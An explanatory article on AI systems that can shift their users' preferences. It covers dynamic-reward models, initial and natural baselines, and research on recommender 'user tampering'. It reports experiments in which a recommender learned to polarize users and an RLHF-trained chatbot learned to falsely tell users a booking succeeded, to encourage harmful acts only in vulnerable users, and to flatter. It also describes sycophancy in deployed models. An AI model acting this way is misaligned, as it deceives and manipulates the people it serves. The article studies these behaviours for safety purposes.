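# Initial-preference baselines for AI systems that can shift their users' preferences

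## What does it mean to judge an AI against a person's earlier preferences?

An AI system that adapts to a person can also change what that person wants. The person's later satisfaction is then weak evidence that the system served them, because the system may have produced it by changing what they want. One response is to judge the system against a baseline of preferences it did not influence, either those the person held before using it or those they would have developed without it.

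In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with the example of Alice. She has health problems, so she tells her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food. So far this is an ordinary change of mind, and a human friend would face the same difficulty. But suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about her health scored better than endlessly encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes her, and she now eats badly, feels no guilt about it and is truly satisfied.

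If someone asks Alice now whether the assistant served her, she will say yes. She would also say yes if it had helped her reach the sound conclusion that she had been worrying over nothing, so her answer doesn't show which happened. At the start, Alice might have been horrified by how things turned out, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because she may have been too anxious then, or her doctor may have cleared her since. We would still need to compare her final satisfaction with how she would feel if the assistant had never tried to influence her.

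### Letting the reward function change

A policy is the rule by which an AI chooses its actions. A reward function scores how good each outcome is, here according to a person's preferences at some moment. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives these scores and adjusts its policy to increase their total. A recommender system is software that picks which videos, posts or products a user sees. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system's policy as taking everything the system has shown the user and everything the user has chosen so far, and returning the next list of items.

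The standard model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$ that the world can be in, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over the horizon, the number of future steps the AI takes into account. An MDP has a single, fixed reward function, so it can represent Alice's fridge filling up with vegetables but has no obvious way to represent her no longer wanting them.

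Carroll and colleagues (2024) extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

The model adds $\Theta$, a set of "cognitive states". Each cognitive state $\theta$ represents whatever in the person affects how they rate an outcome, and each has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same person can rate the same event differently in different cognitive states. The transition function becomes $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which means a single action can change both the world and the person.

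A single reward function can treat Alice's cognitive state as one more fact about the world, but somebody still has to decide which Alice rates each step. The most straightforward reading is that the current one does, and whoever adopts it has picked current satisfaction as the standard, perhaps without noticing. Carroll and colleagues (2024) prove that once someone has chosen a way to score whole histories, any DR-MDP can be turned into an ordinary MDP by storing the entire history in the state and giving the score as a reward at the end. A DR-MDP therefore can't express anything that an MDP can't, but it makes it harder to choose which Alice does the rating by accident.

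Their simplest example has one person, Bob, and two cognitive states, natural and influenced. At each step the AI either does nothing, after which Bob is in his natural state, or shows him conspiracy content, after which he is a conspiracy theorist. He starts out natural. The payoffs are:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's rating | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's rating | −100 | +100 |

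Each row applies whatever state Bob is in. Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to lose his taste for it. Over three steps, natural Bob gives doing nothing 30 points and constantly showing conspiracy content −300, while influenced Bob gives them −300 and +300. No policy is best by both ratings, which Carroll and colleagues (2024) call normatively ambiguous. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, using his preferences at each step, will make him a conspiracy theorist if it plans far enough ahead.

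The numbers are stipulated, and are meant to resemble the values Bob might put on each action if asked in each state. Adding ratings across the two states assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which philosophers and economists dispute. The same paper gives a second example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but when she is energized she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Someone who sides with natural Bob may well side with energized Diana, but no general rule that looks only at the payoffs and transitions can give both answers, because these are identical in the two cases. Choosing a baseline therefore requires a view, from outside the model, about whose judgement deserves authority.

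### Which preferences could do the judging

The initial baseline rates every step by $R_{\theta_0}$, the person's preferences at the start, before the AI has influenced them. The natural baseline uses the preferences the person would have developed without the AI's influence, which change over time because people also change their minds on their own. The alternatives use later preferences that the AI may have shaped, either rating each step by the preferences the person holds at that step or rating all steps by the preferences they hold at the end.

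Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Alice rates a fast-food order at −10 while she cares about her diet, and would rate it at +5 if she lost interest in dieting. Suppose also that without an assistant she would have had a 30% chance of losing interest by March. An order in March then scores −10 against the initial baseline. Against the natural baseline it scores 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 5 = −5.5, which weights each rating by the chance that she would have held it without the assistant. If the assistant has persuaded her to stop caring about her diet, Alice herself rates the order at +5.

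The natural baseline requires a definition of "without the AI". Carroll and colleagues (2024) use an inaction policy, which always does nothing, and consider the probabilities of the various paths the person's cognitive state could take under it. An AI influences the person if its own policy produces different probabilities. The part of a preference change that the AI caused in this sense is the induced preference shift. In Bob's case the initial and natural baselines are the same, because his preferences would not have changed without the AI. In most real cases they differ. A developer can at least try to record someone's initial preferences by asking before deployment, but must estimate the natural ones, because nobody can observe them once the person has started using the system.

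Evaluating an AI against either baseline means rating what happens, without prohibiting the AI from changing anyone. A policy that changes Alice a great deal can still score well if she would have approved of the results beforehand.

Alice's case also leaves open whether her beliefs or her preferences changed. She may care about her health as much as ever, but the assistant persuaded her that fast food would do her little harm. Or she may believe what she always believed about fast food but have stopped caring about her health. "Soothing her concerns" could describe either change. If she has a false belief, someone can tell her the truth and see whether she still wants the burger, but there may be no such test for a changed preference.

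The cognitive state in a DR-MDP combines beliefs and preferences, along with moods and appetites, because current methods for learning reward functions from behaviour do the same. A method that observes someone clicking on clickbait, or turning down food just after breakfast, may record either as a preference. Carroll and colleagues (2024) think that a change of belief alone generally shouldn't count as a change of reward function. They add that separating the two involves its own value judgements. One might, for instance, rate outcomes by what the person would want if their beliefs were correct, so that an AI could not raise its score by deceiving them. Without some such correction, an initial baseline preserves a person's mistakes along with their wants. If Alice chose her diet because of a misread blood test, an AI would still be judged by her preference for that diet.

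*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a similar question about moral judgements that people revise over time. Some revisions reflect deliberation, and an AI should follow those, but it should perhaps ignore others. Telling them apart requires knowing how the change came about, which a record of what someone thought before and after doesn't show.

### Baselines in research on side effects

The idea of a baseline came to this subject from research on side effects, meaning the damage an AI does while pursuing a goal because nobody told it not to. The standard example is a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. Designers can't list in advance everything the robot should avoid damaging, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested penalizing any change to the environment or, slightly better, any departure from what would have happened if the robot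 had done nothing. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) compared the world with one in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. Most approaches of the time measured side effects against inaction, according to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced small test environments.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared different baselines experimentally. At each step their agent received

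$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ pays for the task, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. One candidate for $s'$ was the starting state. The inaction baseline was the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing all along. The stepwise inaction baseline was the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only.

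One of their test worlds is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish rides towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. With the starting state as baseline, and two of the three deviation measures the researchers tried, the agent learned to knock it off. Eating is irreversible, so once the customer has eaten, many states that were within reach at the start are gone for good, and the penalty counts that loss no matter who caused it. Removing the dish prevents the loss. With either inaction baseline the agent left the sushi alone, because in the comparison world the customer eats it too. (The third measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the starting state. It produced no interference, but for an uninteresting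 reason: the agent couldn't get back whatever it did, so the penalty sat at its maximum throughout.)

The same problem arises when the thing being preserved is Alice's views on food rather than the sushi. An AI penalized for every departure from her January preferences has an incentive to prevent departures, including those that come from her doctor, her friends or her own reflection. Carroll and colleagues (2022), who explicitly draw the connection to side-effects research, accept that blindly minimizing the distance from initial preferences would produce a system that actively tries to keep people static. The parallel is looser for an AI that only rates outcomes by the initial preferences. It has a reason to resist Alice's change of mind only if the changed Alice would bring about things the initial Alice dislikes, which she would do by ordering the burger.

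The inaction baseline also has a defect, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another test world, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. In the comparison world the vase breaks, so the vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt. A similar penalty on preferences could reward an assistant for teaching Alice to like cooking and then for putting her off it, because an undisturbed Alice would never have taken it up. The stepwise baseline removed this behaviour by penalizing each change once, when the agent made it. Applied to people, though, it would start each comparison from a person the AI had already changed. After a year of small nudges, it would compare Alice with an Alice who had received all of those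 nudges except the last.

The idea of a baseline is borrowed from side-effects research. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, that field uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact and restraining behaviour, and treats performance separately. A person's baseline preferences can be used to restrain an AI in the same way, but also to judge how well it performed.

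Every version that relies on inaction still needs a definition of inaction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* observes that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would cause a crash, so against that baseline the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. A recommender has to show its users something, and Carroll and colleagues (2022) approximate its absence with one that picks items at random. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, lets the comparison depend on the setting. For teaching software, the standard might be a good human tutor, who also changes what pupils want.

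## Why would an AI gain from changing what its users want?

An AI can learn to change what its users want even if its developers never meant it to. This can happen when its reward depends on how users respond later and some changes in their preferences would make them easier to please. Causing those changes raises the reward, just as better service would, and ordinary training reinforces both in the same way.

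Bob's case shows how the sums work. Suppose the AI's score for each step comes from the preferences Bob holds when the AI acts. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $H$ is the horizon and $\theta_t$ is Bob's cognitive state at step $t$. Natural Bob rates the first piece of conspiracy content −100, and influenced Bob rates each later piece +100. Showing him such content at every step therefore earns $100(H-2)$ points, while doing nothing earns $10H$.

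| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

When the horizon is longer than two steps, the AI does best by making Bob a conspiracy theorist immediately and keeping him one. The objective has no term for persuasion, but the way Bob's mind changes is part of the AI's environment, so a system that models that environment well enough will find that changing his mind increases its reward.

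Natural Bob could express stronger hatred of the idea with a rating below −100, but the rating he needs to protect himself depends on how far ahead the AI looks. At a horizon of 100 steps, he would have to rate the first piece of content below −8,900. And if natural Bob may exaggerate to get his way, influenced Bob may do the same, and natural Bob would then have to go lower still. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the escalation never settles.

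Many recommenders already maximize something close to real-time reward. A recommender that learns by reinforcement is usually rewarded for clicks or other signs of engagement, and people click according to what they want at that moment. A click from Bob is therefore a crude rating based on his current preferences.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive when every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with the inaction policy. This definition doesn't require the AI to aim at anything. Their extreme example is an objective that rewards only randomness. If acting at random happens to change people's preferences, that objective creates an influence incentive under the definition, even though it takes no account of people.

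### Why longer horizons favour influence

The same reasoning covers a broader class of cases. Take a DR-MDP with finitely many states, no randomness in its transitions and just two cognitive states. The person starts in $\theta_0$, and some action within the AI's reach moves them to $\theta_1$ for good. Write $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ for the real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the long run, starting from state $s$ with the person in cognitive state $\theta$. Let $s_1$ be the state just after the influencing action, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never take it. Carroll and colleagues prove that if some policy $\pi$ satisfies

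$$\bar r(\pi, s_1, \theta_1) \; - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) \; > \; \varepsilon$$

for some positive $\varepsilon$, then at any sufficiently long horizon every policy that maximizes $U_{RT}$ influences the person. In words, if an AI could keep the changed person more satisfied on average than it could ever keep the unchanged one, then looking far enough ahead makes changing them optimal.

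The proof formalizes what happened to Bob. Getting to the point of influence takes a fixed number of steps, so it can cost only a fixed amount of reward, while the advantage afterwards keeps growing with every step. However large the initial cost, a long enough horizon repays it. (Bob's own case falls just outside the theorem, because he recovers as soon as the AI stops, but the sums are the same.)

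The condition seems easy to meet. It requires only that some reachable set of preferences be a little easier to satisfy than the present one, and most people's current tastes are probably not the easiest to satisfy that they could have. But the theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, or guarantee that any particular learning method will find the best policy. It also doesn't imply that the influence is bad. A maths tutor who gets a pupil to enjoy algebra and a recommender that gets Bob to enjoy conspiracy theories both meet the condition.

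### Why shorter horizons are no general cure

The obvious remedy is to keep the horizon short. If training counts reward over only ten steps, the AI can't learn a form of influence that takes twenty, and influence that works slowly no longer brings enough reward to make up for what the AI gives up early on. With a horizon of one or two steps, the AI doesn't gain from changing what Bob wants.

With clickbait, the harm comes from a short planning horizon. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an ordinary news article earns a recommender 5 points and a clickbait headline earns 8. Clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned, so the next item earns only 1 point, whatever it is. A recommender that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. Over two steps, however, clickbait followed by anything earns 9, while two ordinary articles earn 10. The best two-step plan is an article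 followed by clickbait, which earns 13. A recommender that makes a new two-step plan at every step therefore keeps postponing the clickbait, but if the session has a fixed end, it serves clickbait last. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern in their version of the example, and add that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

A longer horizon helps here because disillusioned readers eventually click less, which lowers the reward, so a system that looks ahead will avoid disillusioning them. If a change in the user doesn't reduce clicks, or increases them, a longer horizon doesn't protect the user and may make the change more likely. A developer who stops a recommender from showing clickbait by lengthening its horizon might also give it enough steps to learn how to make its users addicted.

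Influence can also switch on and off more than once as the horizon grows. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed cases, an AI must decide at the start whether to influence someone. Influence loses the AI 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influence is the best policy only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another case, it is best at every odd horizon and no even one. Carroll and colleagues don't expect to see anything as odd as the second case in practice. But a developer who shortens the horizon to remove one kind of influence has no guarantee about other kinds, and a real recommender could influence its users in many ways at once.

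### Incentives that a change of training method can expose

A developer may also think a system is short-sighted when it isn't. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. Distributional shift is any change in the data a system encounters, as when a crash predictor trained in summer is used in winter snow. The shift is auto-induced when the system's own behaviour causes it.

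A recommender can shift its audience's average preferences in two ways. It can change what its users are interested in, or it can drive away the users it finds hard to predict. In the second case the average changes although nobody has changed their mind. Like Carroll and colleagues, Krueger and colleagues don't regard such shifts as bad in themselves. A collision alarm that works well also changes its own data, by preventing the crashes it predicts.

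They distinguish between an incentive being present, being revealed to a learner, and being pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. Developers routinely hide incentives. For example, a model would score better by memorizing the answers to its final test, so developers keep the test away from it. Similarly, a one-step horizon is supposed to hide the incentive to change users, because the system never observes how its actions affect them later.

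An apparently unrelated change to the training method can reveal an incentive to shift users' preferences. In population-based training, developers train many copies of a system in parallel and periodically replace the worst performers with duplicates of the best. Each copy may look only one step ahead, but a copy whose earlier recommendations happened to make its users more predictable will score well at the next comparison and survive. Because this selection works over a longer period than each copy's own learning, it can favour shifting users even though no single copy could have learned to do so. Krueger and colleagues observed this in small test problems and in a simulated news feed.

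They also found a route that involves no selection. A learner that usually repeats its last action may credit its current action with a benefit that the same action produced one step earlier. It then keeps choosing an action whose benefit comes only later. A developer can therefore set the horizon to one step, leave the performance measure unchanged, and still get a system that behaves as if its horizon were longer.

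### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace how a recommender comes to have this incentive. They use a causal influence diagram, in which points represent decisions, rewards and the variables between them, and arrows represent causal effects. One variable, which they call the state, is the recommender's record of what it has shown and what the user has clicked. Two students might have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because he is interested in politics and the other because his friends were in the pictures. The system would have identical records for them, but they would respond differently to an article about national politics. So the diagram needs another variable for the user's actual interests, which the system never observes.

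With $A_t$ for a recommendation, $S_t$ for the record, $\theta_t$ for the hidden interests and $R_t$ for the reward, the diagram contains these two routes, among others:

$$A_t \to S_{t+1} \to R_t$$

$$A_t \to \theta_{t+1} \to S_{t+2} \to R_{t+1}$$

The system can earn reward by two routes. On the first, which developers want, it recommends something and the user clicks. On the second, the recommendation changes the user's interests, and the changed interests produce later clicks. The system could therefore gain by changing interests, but whether it would depends on whether it can bring about interests that produce more clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" when it can.

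A system may not learn every strategy it could learn, so they separately define when a system exploits user tampering. They compare the policy it learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. The system exploits user tampering if the two policies would recommend different things in at least one situation. This comparison resembles the natural baseline, but it removes the AI's effect on the person rather than the AI itself.

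Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a standard learning method would exploit it. Their simulated recommender makes 30 consecutive recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. Of the five users, the "strong left" user clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. The "moderate left" user's probabilities are 0.3 for left-wing, 0.25 for centrist and 0.1 for right-wing articles. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist user clicks on centrist articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.2.

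The researchers also let the recommender change users' preferences. Whenever it shows a left-wing or right-wing user an article from the opposite side, that user becomes more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. They modelled this on studies in which exposure to opposing views made some social media users more partisan.

Suppose one right-wing article raises the strong left user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles from 0.4 to 0.44. Showing it loses the recommender 0.3 clicks on average, because it could have shown a left-wing article instead. The recommender then gains an average of 0.04 clicks on each later left-wing article, so it gets more clicks overall if it shows at least eight of them. With 30 recommendations, it can do this by showing the right-wing article early.

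The recommender learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation by trial and error. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simple version over the neural-network version that industry uses because the simple version provably converges on the best policy. They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the type of user, mostly by showing centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles to these users, who had by then become more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist, whom it could not polarize, what the centrist already liked. The same phases appeared with four new users who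 were not used in training, and repeated training runs produced the same strategy.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a crude policy that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has the best record of clicks. It earned about as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since training kept settling on the polarizing strategy when a much less manipulative one was nearly as good. It could also be read as mildly reassuring, because a developer who gave up the polarizing strategy would lose little. (The crude policy is not entirely innocent either, since its ten random recommendations will include about three from the opposing side.)

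The paper acknowledges that its simulation is artificial. The polarizing effect was written into it, nothing outside the feed changes a user's mind, and each user's interaction with the system lasts only 30 articles. The result shows that a standard method will find and use such an effect if it exists, but leaves open how strong the effect is in real people.

### From recommenders to language models

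Developers usually adjust a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. People judge each response after reading it, when it has already had any effect on them. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken standard RLHF to an objective that rates everything by the person's final preferences. Under that objective, the AI gains from changing Bob's preferences even if it plans only one step ahead. If it shows him one conspiracy video, the newly converted Bob rates it at +100, whereas doing nothing would have earned only 10.

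Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a model on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from its own users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, with other language models playing the users. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, who rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

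The model learned different behaviors depending on what pleased the users. Some users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs or violence and rewarded it for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them. Others asked an assistant to book a ticket, but its booking tool always failed. They disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to say the booking had gone through or to suggest the trip might be a bad idea. Users who asked political questions got enthusiastic agreement, however extreme their views.

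Only some of these cases involve changing what users want. The user with the imaginary ticket gains a false belief but keeps the same preferences, and the therapy chatbot mostly exploits a temptation that was already there. The closest parallel to Bob is a fourth setting, in which simulated users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks and nudge users into trying it. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic for most users.

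They argue that it need not be realistic for most users, and support this with an experiment in the therapy setting. They made only some of the users vulnerable, meaning willing to reward harmful encouragement, and gave the rest sensible reactions. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from their character descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, it scored no worse than before training.

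The obvious precautions did not work well. Mixing in safety examples made little difference, even when they were as much as three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

The experiment involved no real users, and all of these results came from conversations of one or two exchanges. Exploratory runs with up to ten exchanges made training unstable and produced no significant increase in harm, which Williams and colleagues attribute to the weakness of their method. The experiment therefore supports the point about short horizons but provides little evidence about what long-horizon training on user feedback would do.

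### Does feedback training cause sycophancy?

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users when they ought to correct them. It is the best-documented behaviour of this kind, and the usual explanation is that people prefer agreement and training amplifies the preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this would happen. Let $g$ equal 1 if a response endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, let $r$ be the response's learned reward, and let $\beta$ measure how hard the training optimizes. In an idealized version of RLHF, the frequency of endorsement changes by

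$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{before}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the original model's responses. Training multiplies the probability of each response by its weight $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, so endorsement becomes more common exactly when endorsing responses carry more weight on average than correcting ones. Suppose a model endorses a certain false belief 20% of the time, and the endorsing responses carry twice the weight. After training it will endorse the belief a third of the time. If it almost never endorsed the belief to begin with, the change will be small. Training amplifies a bias in the learned reward, which in turn comes from the people who made the comparisons. In their experiments, such biases were common and pushed the model's behaviour in the predicted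 direction.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) suggests that preference training contributes less to sycophancy than most researchers had assumed. The study measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. By the end of instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example answers before it sees any preference comparisons, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

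The two results are compatible. According to the formula, preference training increases sycophancy if the reward favours it. Yang and colleagues show that in three models, this training mostly didn't increase sycophancy by much. Those models learned from fixed sets of comparisons, and none went through repeated rounds of training on its own users' feedback, the procedure that produced targeted manipulation in the 2024 experiment.

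How much people reward agreement seems to depend on who they are and what they are asked to do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements. In one of them, Chatbot Arena, which consists of votes by real users, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%, with the rest tied. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right. But when users made unjustified moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of agreement rose to 23 percentage points. In another collection, which sampled people from five countries to study their values, people chose the less agreeable response slightly more often for the same kind of claim. So the bias that would drive the mechanism exists in some real feedback, and it was strongest where ordinary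 users voted for the responses they liked.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a description of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, without any further training. An assistant that remembers its users always has this kind of information.

### What deployed systems have done

The simulations show that ordinary training produces systems that change or exploit people when researchers build in opportunities to do so. The evidence on deployed systems is mostly about agreement and flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which 11 language models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than people did. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models sided with the user regardless of which party the user was.

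Feedback training has also reportedly gone wrong in a released product. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributes a deterioration in its models' behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. Yang and colleagues mention deaths and delusions that people have linked to sycophantic chatbots, the lawsuits against OpenAI that followed, and protests from users who had come to depend on its model GPT-4o. The lawsuits don't establish what caused the deaths. The protests suggest that users may defend a system that has harmed some of them, much as influenced Bob would.

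None of this shows a deployed system accepting a lower reward now to make its users easier to satisfy later. A sycophantic model tells people what they already want to hear. That may well harden their views, but it pays off immediately, so no long horizon is needed to explain it. Carroll and colleagues regard it as an open question whether commercial recommenders have discovered harmful long-term strategies. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, answering it would require comparing a recommender's policy with the one that the same training would have produced on users whose preferences it could not affect, and such users exist only in simulations.

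## How can a recommender's effect on preferences be estimated and penalized?

Before releasing a recommender, a developer can also use simulated users to estimate how it would change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose building simulated users from the records of real ones, running the new recommender on them and tracking how their preferences move. If the developer dislikes the result, they can use the same simulated users to train a recommender that does better against the initial and natural baselines. The method depends on assumptions about how people's choices follow from their preferences and what they would have come to want without the recommender, and ordinary data can't settle either one.

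### Working back from choices to preferences

A platform's logs record the slates it showed each user (a slate is the list of items on offer at one moment) and the item the user picked from each. They don't record what the user wanted. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at step $t$ by a list of numbers, $u_t$, and each item by a list $x$ of the same length. The value of the chosen item to the user is

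$$\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^\top x_t$$

which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose the only two features are cooking and politics, and Alice starts with preferences (1, 0), all cooking. A recipe video at (1, 0) is worth 1 to her, a political video at (0, 1) is worth nothing, and a film about school meals, at (0.89, 0.45), is worth 0.89. The paper calls this value engagement, although the recommender only ever sees which item she picks.

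Getting from picks to preferences takes a choice model, an assumed rule linking the two. The paper uses a version of the conditional logit model from economics:

$$P(x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^\top u_t}$$

Here $P(s_t = x)$ is the item's share of the slate, and $\beta$ measures how consistently people pick what they value most. If a slate is half recipes and half politics, Alice picks a recipe 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 98% of the time when $\beta$ is 4.

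A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then takes a user's slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model combines this distribution with the next slate to give each item a probability, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the item the user picked. The network never receives users' true preferences, and it learns about them and how they change only because this helps predict the next pick.

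Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a known choice model is a strong assumption, but argue that it is nearly unavoidable. A standard algorithm can learn hidden states and their link to observations together, but it requires the hidden states to change linearly and to have a known number of dimensions, and they expect neither to be true of people. They add that earlier simulations of preference change made a stronger assumption by taking as known the whole rule by which preferences develop. A developer could avoid assuming a choice model by predicting only behaviour, but would then have no estimate of Alice's earlier preferences to use as a baseline.

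### Running a recommender before its release

To forecast how a new recommender would affect a user's preferences, the network reads her real history and estimates the probabilities of her possible current preferences. The new recommender supplies a slate. The computer draws her choice from the predicted probabilities, adds the slate and the choice to her history, and repeats the process for as many steps as the developer wants. Averaging over many runs gives the likely spread of her preferences at each future step. The network has to generalize, since its training data contains no history produced by the new recommender. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will be varied enough to make this possible, since they usually come from many different recommenders.

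If the platform has already shifted Alice's interest from recipes to politics, a forecast that starts today will treat politics as her starting point. A second network therefore estimates her initial preferences from her later choices. A third uses that estimate to simulate how her preferences would have developed if a different recommender had served her from the beginning. Together, these two networks supply both baselines for a particular person. However, the second network doesn't recover the rest of her earlier state of mind, such as what she expected the feed to contain. In tests, the third network was somewhat less accurate than the other two.

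### Scoring a shift

The forecasts show where preferences would go but not whether that is a bad thing. Instead of defining bad shifts, Carroll and colleagues pick out some shifts they are fairly willing to trust, which they call safe, and measure departures from those:

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[ (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}} \right]$$

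In this formula, $x_t^\pi$ is the item the user picks under policy $\pi$, $u_t^\pi$ represents her preferences under that policy, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ represents her preferences under the baseline. Each term measures how much better the item suits her preferences under the policy than her preferences under the baseline.

Suppose Alice's preferences are (0.6, 0.8) after a month of political clips and would have been (0.8, 0.6) without the recommender, because an election was coming up anyway.

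| Item she picks | Value to Alice now | Value to initial Alice | Value to undisturbed Alice | $D$ from initial | $D$ from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political video (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| School meals film (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Recipe video (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Alice's preferences have moved equally far in all three rows, but the measure is 0.8 in one, zero in another and negative in the last, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. It detects a change only when Alice consumes things that her baseline self would have valued less. A recommender could therefore change her preferences completely and still get a good score by showing her recipes. The paper notes that other measures could be used instead.

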